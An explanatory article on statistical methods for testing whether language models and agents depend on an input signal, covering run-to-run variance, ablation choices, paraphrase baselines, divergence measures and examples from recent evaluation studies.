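# Testing whether a language model uses an input signal when only a few runs are available

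## What it means to say that a model uses a signal

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it acts, receives the outcome and acts again. Suppose an agent is searching for a good chemical recipe by proposing one, receiving its yield and proposing another. By the twentieth attempt, its input contains nineteen earlier results. The agent may be using those results to choose better recipes, or it may be proposing the recipes it would have proposed without them, based on chemistry in its training data. The log would look like progress in either case, because the best yield so far can never fall.

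Researchers may ask whether a medical model's advice depends on the patient's gender, whether a hint in the prompt changes the answer, or whether models learn from experimental results. Published researchers disagree about the last question. The signal is the part of the input that such a question is about. To test whether a model uses it, researchers usually run the same task a few times under each of two conditions, an intact one with the signal as given and an altered one with the signal removed, shuffled or replaced. They then compare the scores.

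### From the question to a measurable claim

Comparing one output from each condition settles very little, because a model often gives different outputs to the same input. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore put the question in terms of distributions. For an input x, the output distribution D(x) gives the probability of every text the model could produce. Altering the input to x′ gives a distribution D(x′), and two hypotheses compete:

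H₀: D(x) = D(x′), so the alteration has no effect.

H₁: D(x) ≠ D(x′), so the alteration has an effect.

One output per condition gives one draw from each distribution, and two draws can easily differ even when H₀ is true. Repeated draws show how much the outputs vary within a condition, which is the baseline for judging any difference between conditions.

Nobody can write out D(x) in full, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Researchers instead reduce each output to something they can compare. Most experiments use a score, while Rauba and colleagues use similarity of meaning. This reduction loses information. For example, if the recipe agent responds to its earlier results by choosing different recipes with the same yields, its scores don't reflect the change. Rauba and colleagues accept that their test has the same limit. When it finds no difference,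 the full distributions may still differ in ways that the similarity measure misses.

Because the researcher alters the signal, a difference in the model's behaviour beyond chance is an effect of that alteration. Reliance means that the model's behaviour depends causally on the signal under stated conditions. The conditions matter because an agent could rely on earlier results in a search of twenty attempts but not in a search of three.

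### Four claims that go by the name of use

Saying that the agent "uses" its earlier results may only mean that those results are present in its input. Even this needs checking. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that an agent's software constructs the text for each model call and may include only some of the conversation history. A yield recorded in the experimenter's log may therefore never reach the model.

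A different claim is that the signal can be decoded from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the signal from the activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) warns that a successful probe does not show whether the property affects the model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

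Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to measure the gap between what a probe can decode from a model's activations and what drives the model's answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model, to answer wrongly when judging statements true or false. They then deleted chosen features using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of many separate features, and checked whether the answer changed. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting features that only the probe was highly sensitive to flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent.

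The comparison favoured the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to about 12 percent versus 8.5 percent. These results come from one model and one probe, so the percentages may not hold for others. Still, the probe's top features were a poor guide to which features affected the output.

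A model depends on a signal if its outputs change when the signal changes, which is hypothesis H₁. For a patient's gender, this is usually the only question. For the recipe agent, a further question is whether the signal improves the score. Dependence does not guarantee that it does, because a misleading result or a wrong hint can change the outputs and make them worse.

Outputs can also change a great deal while the score stays the same. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on reasoning in Greek. It answered 72.9 percent of the same 1,000 questions correctly both before and after. But the median length of its written reasoning fell from 1,010 words to 150, and the reasoning switched to Greek, which the original model had not used for any question. The experiment changed the training rather than the input, so it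 shows how much an accuracy figure can miss but does not test reliance on a signal. A score difference between conditions is evidence of dependence, since scores come from outputs, but equal scores don't rule dependence out.

### Why the same input gives different scores

A run is one complete execution of the task under one condition, giving one score. Repeating a run with nothing changed often gives a different score.

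The most familiar cause of differences between runs is token sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most probable token; at temperature zero the software always picks that token. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, makes a sampled run reproducible only if the model, the input and the numerical environment also stay the same. A seed cannot prevent a live web page from changing or control how a commercial server processes the request.

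The server matters because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 gives a different result when the last two numbers are swapped. Servers process requests in batches, and the shape of the batch affects the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore produce different tokens alone and in a batch, even at temperature zero. The discrepancy only matters where two candidate tokens are nearly tied, but a long answer has many places where that can happen. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) credits He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying this batch dependence as the main source of variation at temperature zero. The lab explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that batch size varies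 with the load on the server.

How much this changes a score depends on the model and the test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero in twelve configurations that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. One seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 9 points on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 1 point on MATH500, another mathematics set. The AIME variation disappeared when they switched to 32-bit arithmetic.

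Agents amplify small differences, because each action changes what the model reads next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent at temperature zero on a bug in Django, a web framework. The runs matched for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code in general. The first run searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Over ten repeated runs on a benchmark of 500 such tasks, each agent configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

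Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs than benchmark averages do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the same model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. But the variation is not always large. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks, and the model received full marks on 42 tasks in every run and never received them on six. A researcher therefore has to measure the variation for the agent and task being studied, and cannot rely on a figure measured for a different agent or task.

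When a comparison requires training the models, training adds another source of variation. A training seed sets things like the order of the data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than every difference between training recipes that they had been interpreting from single runs. The standard deviations over three training seeds in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) mostly lie between 1 and 3 points, with one at 6.9. Fixing the seed may not be enough to remove this variation, because *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites earlier work in which low-level nondeterminism during training produced about as much variance as a new seed.

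### Why there are so few runs

More runs would solve these problems, but they cost money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices from $64 to $2,270 for one pass over an agent benchmark, across five benchmarks and three frontier models. SWE-bench Verified, one of the cheaper benchmarks per task, costs $715 with the model listed as Claude 5, so five runs in each of two conditions would cost over $7,000. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that three repeats of every cell in its design would cost about $7,500. The study repeated all the baselines and nine of the cells that tested its methods, and ran the other fifteen once.

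Adding more training runs is even harder. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect and about 40 to detect an effect half that size, but they lacked the resources to run even 11.

The budget argument is sometimes weaker than it sounds. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a study of errors in scientific agents, omits error bars because of the "prohibitive" cost of repeated runs, but it reports that the full evaluation cost about $350, so two more repeats would have cost roughly $700. The study set the temperature to zero where possible for stability, but the results of Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that this is a poor substitute for repeating the run.

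### The statistical vocabulary

In a hypothetical experiment, the recipe agent makes five runs with its earlier results intact and five with them shuffled, so that each yield appears beside the wrong recipe. Each run's score is the quality of its final recipe, from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 66, 60, 70, 62, 67 | 65 | 4 | 1.79 |
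| Altered | 59, 49, 65, 61, 56 | 58 | 6 | 2.68 |

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of runs, which is 325 / 5 = 65 for the intact condition. The standard deviation describes how far individual runs scatter around the mean. The intact scores differ from the mean by 1, −5, 5, −3 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 64. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 64 / 4 = 16, and the square root of 16 gives a standard deviation of 4.

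The standard error describes how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the whole experiment. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 4 / √5 = 1.79. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

A 95 percent confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the true mean. Across repeated experiments, 95 percent of these intervals would contain the true mean, provided the method's assumptions hold. With five runs and roughly bell-shaped scores, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, so the interval for the intact condition's mean is about 60 to 70. Welch's t-test assesses the uncertainty in the 7-point gap between the two conditions.

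A confidence interval can show that chance could explain a seemingly notable result. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* re-examines a 2024 paper that highlighted how models' scores varied across 50 versions of the same 100 mathematics problems. One model's scores ranged from about 69 to 81 percent. But the model scored 74 percent on the original 100 questions, and with so few right-or-wrong answers, that score has a confidence interval of roughly 65 to 82 percent, which contains the whole range.

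A simpler experiment makes the remaining terms easier to explain. A researcher runs twelve different recipe tasks, each once with the signal intact and once with it altered, and counts how often the intact run scores higher. There are no ties. The null hypothesis is that altering the signal has no effect on the score. If that is true, the intact run has a 50% chance of scoring higher in each pair, and is expected to do so in six of the twelve.

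Suppose the intact run wins ten of the twelve. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of twelve tosses, 158 contain at least ten wins for one side or the other, so p = 158 / 4,096 = 0.039. Researchers call a result significant if its p-value is at or below the significance level, a threshold chosen in advance and usually set at 0.05. Ten wins are significant at that level, but nine would not be, because the p-value would be 0.146.

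A false positive is a significant result when the signal has no effect. In that case, this design produces one 3.9 percent of the time. A false negative is a non-significant result when the signal has an effect. If the intact run truly wins 80 percent of pairs, the chance of a false negative is 44 percent. Power is the chance of detecting the effect, which here is 56 percent.

A p-value of 0.039 is often misread as a 3.9 percent chance that the null hypothesis is true. If a laboratory tests 100 signals with the twelve-pair design, and ten of them have the 80 percent effect while the other 90 have none, it can expect between five and six true positives and between three and four false ones. Nearly four in ten of its significant results would then be wrong. That share depends on how many of the tested signals have an effect, which a p-value does not measure.

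A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. If the intact run won 540 of 1,000 pairs, its advantage would be small, but p would be about 0.01, lower than for ten wins out of twelve. ICLR Blogposts treats p-values as a coarse first filter for separating signal from noise, which seems about right. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the model ignores the signal. With twelve pairs, a true win rate of 80 percent would still give a p-value above 0.05 almost half the time.

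## Choosing what to change, what to compare it with and what to measure

In the invented experiment, the recipe agent averaged 65 points with its earlier results intact and 58 with them shuffled. Even if chance did not produce the 7-point gap, it could mean either that the agent learns from accurate results or that it would do just as well with no results and loses points only because the shuffled ones are wrong. The experiment did not include runs without any results, which would distinguish these two explanations.

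### Four ways to alter a signal

Researchers can delete a signal, replace it with a neutral value, shuffle it or reverse it. For the recipe agent, each of these changes tests something different.

| Alteration | What the agent reads | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The recipes it has tried, without yields | Does the agent do better with yields than without them? |
| Replace | Each recipe beside the words "yield not recorded" | The same, with the layout of the input kept |
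| Shuffle | The true yields, each beside the wrong recipe | Does it matter which yield belongs to which recipe? |
| Reverse | High yields shown as low, and low yields as high | Do the agent's choices follow the direction of the yields? |

Deleting the signal is the simplest change, but it shortens the input and can make it look odd, and the model may react to that. Substituting a neutral value only partly avoids the problem, because the neutral value can also carry information. If the agent reads that every recipe yielded 50, it has reason to conclude that the choice of recipe makes no difference. Trying several replacements shows how much the result depends on the one chosen. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, keeps the requests from an agent's earlier tasks and replaces the agent's replies with agreeable text, unrelated random text or nothing. Other variants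 make the requests, or both the requests and the replies, random or empty.

Shuffling keeps more of the input constant. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a small model trained to imitate language-model agents, partly from numerical summaries of their reasoning. The control condition swapped these summaries between agents within the same date and round, so the small model received the same summaries but attached to the wrong agents. A shuffle therefore tests only the link it breaks. The recipe agent can still see from shuffled yields that a yield of 90 is possible, and if that leads it to keep searching, it benefits as much in shuffled runs as in intact ones.

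Short lists need care, because a random shuffle leaves one item in its original place on average, however long the list is. One correct pairing hardly matters among nineteen yields, but it leaves a third of the signal intact when there are only three. The shuffled pairing should also stay the same throughout a run, since an agent that sees one recipe with a yield of 80 and later with a yield of 35 may notice that something is wrong. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, avoided both problems in a study of models that predict a player's choices between options with unknown payoffs. Each simulated player received the whole reward sequence of one other player, and never their own. Xie also tried deletion and placeholders, and warns that the three operations are "not interchangeable definitions of ablation" (ablation means removing a part to see what changes).

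Reversing a signal should give the largest contrast, which helps when there are only a few runs. An agent that trusts reversed yields should end up with worse recipes than an agent that has no yields. Researchers can also reverse part of a signal. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) flips 20, 40 and 60 percent of an external evaluation signal to test a method that rewrites prompts in response to feedback. If each evaluation is either right or wrong, most are still right after 20 or 40 percent are flipped, but most are wrong after 60 percent are flipped, which is where the method's performance declined. The method also received turn-by-turn feedback that did not depend on the flipped signal, and this probably reduced the decline.

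### When altered feedback misleads

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that the recipe experiment lacks. Its agents answered questions by searching a Wikipedia-like environment, with at most eight steps per question. Only the search results changed between conditions, while the prompt, available actions and text-generation settings stayed the same. In the clean condition, a search returned the evidence the agent had asked for. In the no-feedback condition, it returned no evidence, so the agent had to rely on what the model already knew. In the shuffled condition, it returned off-target paragraphs from other pages supplied with the same question.

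| Model | Task | No feedback | Clean | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA (F1) | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA (F1) | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FEVER (accuracy) | 67.1 | 84.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FEVER (accuracy) | 42.5 | 68.2 | 3.1 |

HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one page. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim. In every row, the agent did worse with shuffled evidence than with none.

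Qwen2.5-7B scores 40.1 points lower on HotpotQA with shuffled evidence than with clean evidence. Losing the clean evidence accounts for 22.5 of those points, and being given wrong evidence accounts for the other 17.6. A researcher who ran only the clean and shuffled conditions could conclude that search was worth 40 points to this agent, nearly twice its actual value. The overestimate would be much larger for GPT-4o, which gained 13.1 points from clean evidence but scored 63 points lower with shuffled evidence than with clean.

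Wrong evidence lowered scores even when it looked plausible. When searches returned pages on related topics that did not contain the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below its 22.3 with no feedback. Whether the wrong evidence persisted mattered more than whether it looked absurd. When only the first search returned wrong evidence and later ones worked normally, the score recovered to 39.1. Wrong results also lowered scores outside search. On arithmetic problems with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83 percent with correct results, 52 percent in the fallback condition and 14 percent with wrong results.

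An agent can score low with shuffled evidence because it runs out of steps while still looking for something useful, even if it didn't believe what it read. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps with shuffled evidence, so it may have failed some questions this way.

For the recipe agent, suppose that five more runs with no yields shown had averaged 57. Accurate results would then add about 8 points, and shuffled results would do little harm beyond removing that information. If those runs had averaged 65, accurate results would add nothing, and the whole gap between accurate and shuffled results would come from the agent relying on false ones. The agent uses its earlier results in both cases, but accurate results improve its performance only in the first.

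### Every edit changes more than the signal

A researcher testing whether a patient's gender affects a model's diagnosis can change only the words that express gender. Changing "male" to "female" also changes the tokens, how common they are and how they fit the surrounding sentence. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that combines the variable of interest with incidental changes. Asking for "the effect of gender" assumes that every way of wording the change would affect the model in the same way, which statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. Language models often violate this assumption, because rewording a question can change their answers even when its meaning stays the same.

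Yang and colleagues test whether the gender swap changes the output more than a baseline perturbation, which is an edit that shouldn't matter. One of their baselines adds an irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text as the gender swap does. For each patient description, they measured the share of tokens that the swap changed, then had GPT-5.2 reword the original to change a similar share, with up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. In one 58-token description, the swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

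Matching the size of the edits matters because bigger edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased between 5 and 60 percent of the tokens in 100 patient descriptions and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage at home. The share of changed answers rose from 6 percent with the smallest edits to 14 percent with the largest. It rose from 5 to 13 percent when the question was whether the patient needed a visit to a clinic or emergency department. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a thorough rewrite would therefore make the model look less sensitive to gender than it is.

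They tested the method on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, after removing those where gender was clinically relevant. For an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 percent of answers and the matched paraphrases changed 14.1 percent, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9 percent figure would suggest substantial gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter model, gender swaps changed 7.4 percent of answers and paraphrases changed 6.0 percent, a small but significant difference (p = 0.038). The smaller model's result therefore does not show that gender never matters.

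#### A published result with a baseline added

Yang and colleagues also re-examined MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that other researchers had used to argue that gender and writing style affect models' medical decisions. Four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed the gender, made the language uncertain ("maybe", "I think") or made the language colourful ("really", exclamation marks). Two Llama models answered three questions about each patient: whether they could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed resources such as laboratory tests. Comparing each edit with matched paraphrases on five measures of change gave 120 tests (4 edits × 3 questions × 5 measures × 2 models).

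Five of the 120 tests were significant after a Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives by dividing the significance level by the number of tests in a group (here, twelve). All five involved colourful language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question for either model.

The measured effect of colourful language depended heavily on the baseline. On the question about managing at home, the share of the smaller model's answers that changed was 26 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the added sentence, but only 17 points higher than with matched paraphrases. For the larger model, the difference was 10 points against the added sentence and 2 points against the paraphrases. A short added sentence was too small an edit to compare with a rewrite of half the text.

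Edits need to be compared with paraphrases as well as with repeats of the original prompt, because repeats control only for randomness in the output, whereas paraphrases control for the model's sensitivity to any change in the input. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and found that 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model differed by more than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 had no significant effect when compared with paraphrases. The count of 12 is not an exact measure of that sensitivity, because the two comparisons also used different statistics, and testing whether one edit has a larger effect than another is more demanding than testing whether an edit has any effect. Yang and colleagues do not try to work out how much each difference contributed.

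#### Checking that the test can find anything

This many non-significant results could mean that the test is too strict. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger model's, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than paraphrasing changed. As a negative control, they asked the same question after raising the patient's age by one year. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant difference from paraphrasing, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). The larger model's results were similar. The positive control shows that the test can detect a very large effect, but it provides little evidence about whether 100 descriptions are enough to detect a small one.

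The paraphrases were also imperfect, because rewording a medical description can shift its emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable, which may justify a different answer. Yang and colleagues point out that a paraphrase that alters the meaning makes the test conservative, because the effect of the gender swap then has to exceed a larger baseline. They therefore read a non-significant result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing", which is a weaker claim than "no effect". Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test.

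When the targeted edit changed more than 20 percent of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little. This makes the non-significant results for uncertain language more convincing, because the targeted edits did not have a significantly larger effect than even these milder paraphrases. It also makes the five significant results for colourful language slightly less certain, although half of those paraphrases made at least 97 percent of the intended amount of change.

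The recipe agent needs the same two controls. A suitable baseline perturbation would present the true yields as a table instead of a list. If that lowers the agent's score by 6 points, a 7-point drop from shuffling is weak evidence that it uses the yields. As a positive control, the researcher could name an excellent recipe in the input. If even that doesn't raise the score, either the agent isn't reading this part of its input or the score can't reflect the benefit.

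### Choosing the measure

The 14.9 percent from MedQA is a flip rate, the share of items on which the model's answer differs between the original and the edited input. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure changes in the model's confidence that leave the answer the same.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 before an edit and 0.85 after it. "Yes" remains the more probable answer, so there is no flip, although the probability of "no" has tripled. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities directly. Call them P and Q, and let M be their average:

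JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares one set of probabilities with another. It takes each possible answer k in turn and adds up:

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) × log₂(P(k) / M(k))

With base-2 logarithms, JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible answer. In the example, P = (0.95, 0.05), Q = (0.85, 0.15) and M = (0.90, 0.10).

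KL(P‖M) = 0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.10) = 0.0741 − 0.0500 = 0.0241

KL(Q‖M) = 0.85 × log₂(0.85 / 0.90) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15 / 0.10) = −0.0701 + 0.0877 = 0.0176

JSD is the average of 0.0241 and 0.0176, or about 0.021. Comparing this with two other changes shows how differently the measures behave:

| Probability of "yes" | Flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
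| 0.52 → 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 |
| 0.95 → 0.05 | Yes | 0.714 |

The flip rate counts the trivial change in the second row as much as the complete reversal in the third, and misses the change in the first row.

These flips are for a model that always gives its more probable answer. If the model samples its answers instead, some will flip even without an edit. When one of two possible answers has a fixed probability of 0.95, two independent samples differ 9.5 percent of the time. If an edit lowers that probability to 0.85, a sample from before the edit and one from after it differ 18.5 percent of the time. A flip rate from sampled answers is therefore hard to interpret without the flip rate for an unchanged input.

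#### How much the choice affects power

Yang and colleagues ran simulations to find out how often each measure would detect an effect of known size. They started with the Llama models' real answers to the unedited questions, expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They added random noise to represent the model's general sensitivity, and extra noise of a chosen size to represent the targeted edit. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings.

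On the question about visits, JSD and KL detected the effect almost every time. The flip rate and two measures of overall agreement between answers rarely did better than the 5 percent expected by chance. When there was no true effect, the tests gave false positives 4.3 percent of the time on average, close to the intended 5 percent. JSD and KL did better partly because they used the simulated probabilities themselves, while the other measures used single answers drawn from those probabilities, which adds sampling noise.

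Researchers need the model's next-token probabilities to calculate JSD and KL, and some commercial models do not provide them. For a long answer, the next-token probabilities mean little, so researchers have to compare whole texts or scores instead.

#### Measuring direction as well as size

A large JSD shows that the output changed, but not which way. In a test of gender bias, the direction is often the point. Yang and colleagues measured it using Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, asked which profession each person had, and recorded the log-odds of "professor". They then compared each gender-swapped biography with a paraphrased version, using a regression:

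Δ = β × d + ε

Here Δ is the log-odds for the swapped biography minus the log-odds for the paraphrase. The value of d is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and ε is the part of Δ that the swap's direction does not explain. If gender swaps only disturbed the answers at random, β would be close to zero.

Yang and colleagues found a β of about −0.5, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰, which means that making a person female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. For a biography on which the model was evenly split, that would lower the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 percent. But the model's log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so it was rarely evenly split, and a shift of half a unit almost never changed its answer. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases, and the average JSD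 was only 0.005 higher. A researcher who looked only at flips could have concluded that the model was practically unbiased. With a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the difference in flip rate for the related Qwen3-8B model was not significant (p = 0.093), although its regression coefficient was still about −0.55.

Whether such a bias matters depends on how people use the model. A shift that almost never changes the model's answer has little practical effect if users only read that answer, but it could matter more if they rank people by the model's confidence. In either case, the shift is strong evidence that the model relies on the signal.

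Direction also matters in Yang and colleagues' re-examination of DiscrimEval, a test in which models make yes-or-no decisions about people with different demographic profiles. For the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average across 70 scenarios. Yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons was significant against paraphrases. The significance tests only checked whether demographic edits caused larger changes than paraphrases did. They could miss an edit that consistently pushed answers one way if paraphrases caused changes of the same size in both directions. A directional test against the same paraphrases would be more informative.

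For the recipe agent, a more sensitive measure would be one closer to the decision that the signal should affect. The final score depends on everything that happens in a run, so a researcher could also record how often the agent's next recipe keeps the ingredients of the best one so far. That rate should respond more directly than the score if the agent reads its yields. The researcher has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the best raises the chance of a false positive.

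### Why a used signal may leave the score unchanged

The same information may appear in more than one part of the input. A medical description might identify a woman as "28F" and later call her "she", so deleting only "28F" would still leave her sex in the text. A researcher who deletes each cue separately could find no effect either time, even though the model depends on having at least one of them. Altering all the cues together avoids this problem.

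Xie's study shows how well one cue can substitute for another. In one setting, simulated players chose almost entirely on the basis of past rewards. Xie gave several models the players' past choices and rewards, then replaced the rewards with another player's. The replacement raised the prediction error of the rule that had generated the choices by 2.067 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, but raised the error of a fine-tuned LLaMA model by only 0.194 and that of a smaller Transformer by only 0.084. A separate LLaMA model trained without rewards had an error of 0.475, compared with 0.392 for the one trained with rewards and 1.386 for random guessing. Players tend to return to options that have given high rewards, so their choices contain much information about the rewards. Xie's experiments don't establish whether the models reconstruct the rewards or simply learn patterns in the choices.

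The recipe agent could have the same problem if the researcher replays a log from an earlier run. An agent that saw the true yields would have tried more and more variations on the good recipes, so the agent reading the log could partly infer the yields from the list of recipes, even after the researcher deletes the yields themselves. The researcher can avoid this by starting a new run and altering the yields from the first step, because the agent's choice of recipes then can't reflect true yields it never saw.

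A score near its maximum can also hide reliance. On the *cua-speedrun* tasks where GPT-6 Astra always received full marks, a hint could not raise its score, even if the model read the hint and followed it. The question about medical resources had a similar problem, because Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 unedited descriptions. In Yang and colleagues' simulations of this case, the two measures of overall agreement never detected an effect of any size, while JSD still did. Tasks that the agent always fails are no more useful. Researchers can use a pilot study to find tasks of medium difficulty, as long as they select the tasks before comparing the conditions.

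Finally, a signal may help on some items and hurt on others. If a patient's gender leads a model to the right diagnosis on ten questions and to the wrong one on ten others, removing it changes twenty answers and leaves the accuracy the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a similar pattern when GPT-4.1 judged which of two models had given the better answer to each of 500 prompts. Changing the judge's instructions to put accuracy first moved the overall score by only 0.49 points out of 100 but changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 26.9 percent of prompts.

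Much of that 26.9 percent was variation between runs. Rerunning the original setup, at temperature zero and with the same version of the model, changed the outcome on 21.2 percent of prompts but moved the overall score by about one point. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved in one model's favour and 49 in the other's, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Yorke subtracts the disagreement between reruns, averaged over the two setups, and attributes the remaining 6.7 percentage points to the new instructions, with a confidence interval of 4.4 to 9.1. The judge did respond to the instructions, although the overall score hardly moved.

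Most of the unstable outcomes were close calls. A rerun changed the outcome for 43.4 percent of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties, but for only about 5 percent of those with the widest margins. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes the same pattern in web agents, where two runs can have nearly identical success rates and still disagree on many individual tasks. Comparing conditions item by item can therefore reveal effects that an average hides, but only if the researcher also compares two runs of the same condition this way.

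### Reruns in which nothing relevant changed

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged harness (the software that connects a model to its task) on the same twenty games. The scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. The original result of 53.56 was the second highest of the ten, about 5 points above their average. This variation does not undermine the main finding for that harness, since all ten scores were far above its starting score of 20.38, but it would make a difference of a few points hard to interpret.

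*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, had less variation. Across three complete reruns, the success rates of two models had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Scoring one fixed set of transcripts three times with a language-model judge gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Rescoring takes much less compute than rerunning the agents and can be used to measure the noise the judge adds, but it cannot replace reruns because it leaves out all the variation in what the agents do.

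*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) provides the clearest example of a difference without a cause. It describes a system of four agents for diagnosing rare diseases. An agent called the Diagnostician ranks the possible diseases. The other three run afterwards and cannot change the ranking. The Verifier checks the top diagnosis, the Interrogator suggests what to test next, and the Narrator writes a summary. Chen removed each of these three in turn, reran the system on 624 patients, and measured how often the correct disease came first. Chen did this in two settings, with the Diagnostician ranking either 10 or 30 candidate diseases.

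| Agent removed | Change with 10 candidates | Change with 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | −1.28 points | −1.76 points |
| Narrator | +2.40 points | +0.80 points |
| Interrogator | +0.80 points | +0.16 points |

All six changes should have been zero, but each rerun called the Diagnostician again at a temperature of 0.3, and it scored the diseases slightly differently. The largest change had a p-value of 0.063, and someone who did not know how the system worked could have taken it as a sign that writing summaries makes the diagnoses worse. Chen recommends checking whether a removed component can affect the measured outcome, and publishing the spread between reruns of the unchanged system beside any comparison of this kind.

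## Deciding what counts as an independent run

A researcher gives a model 1,000 questions, runs the whole test three times and finds that the model answers 60 percent correctly. If all 3,000 answers are independent, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 3,000) = 0.0089, or about 0.9 percentage points.

Suppose the three runs scored 57, 60 and 63 percent. Their standard deviation is 3 points, so the standard error of their mean is 3 / √3, or about 1.7 points. With only three runs, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 53 to 67 percent. The calculation from 3,000 answers gives an interval of 58 to 62 percent.

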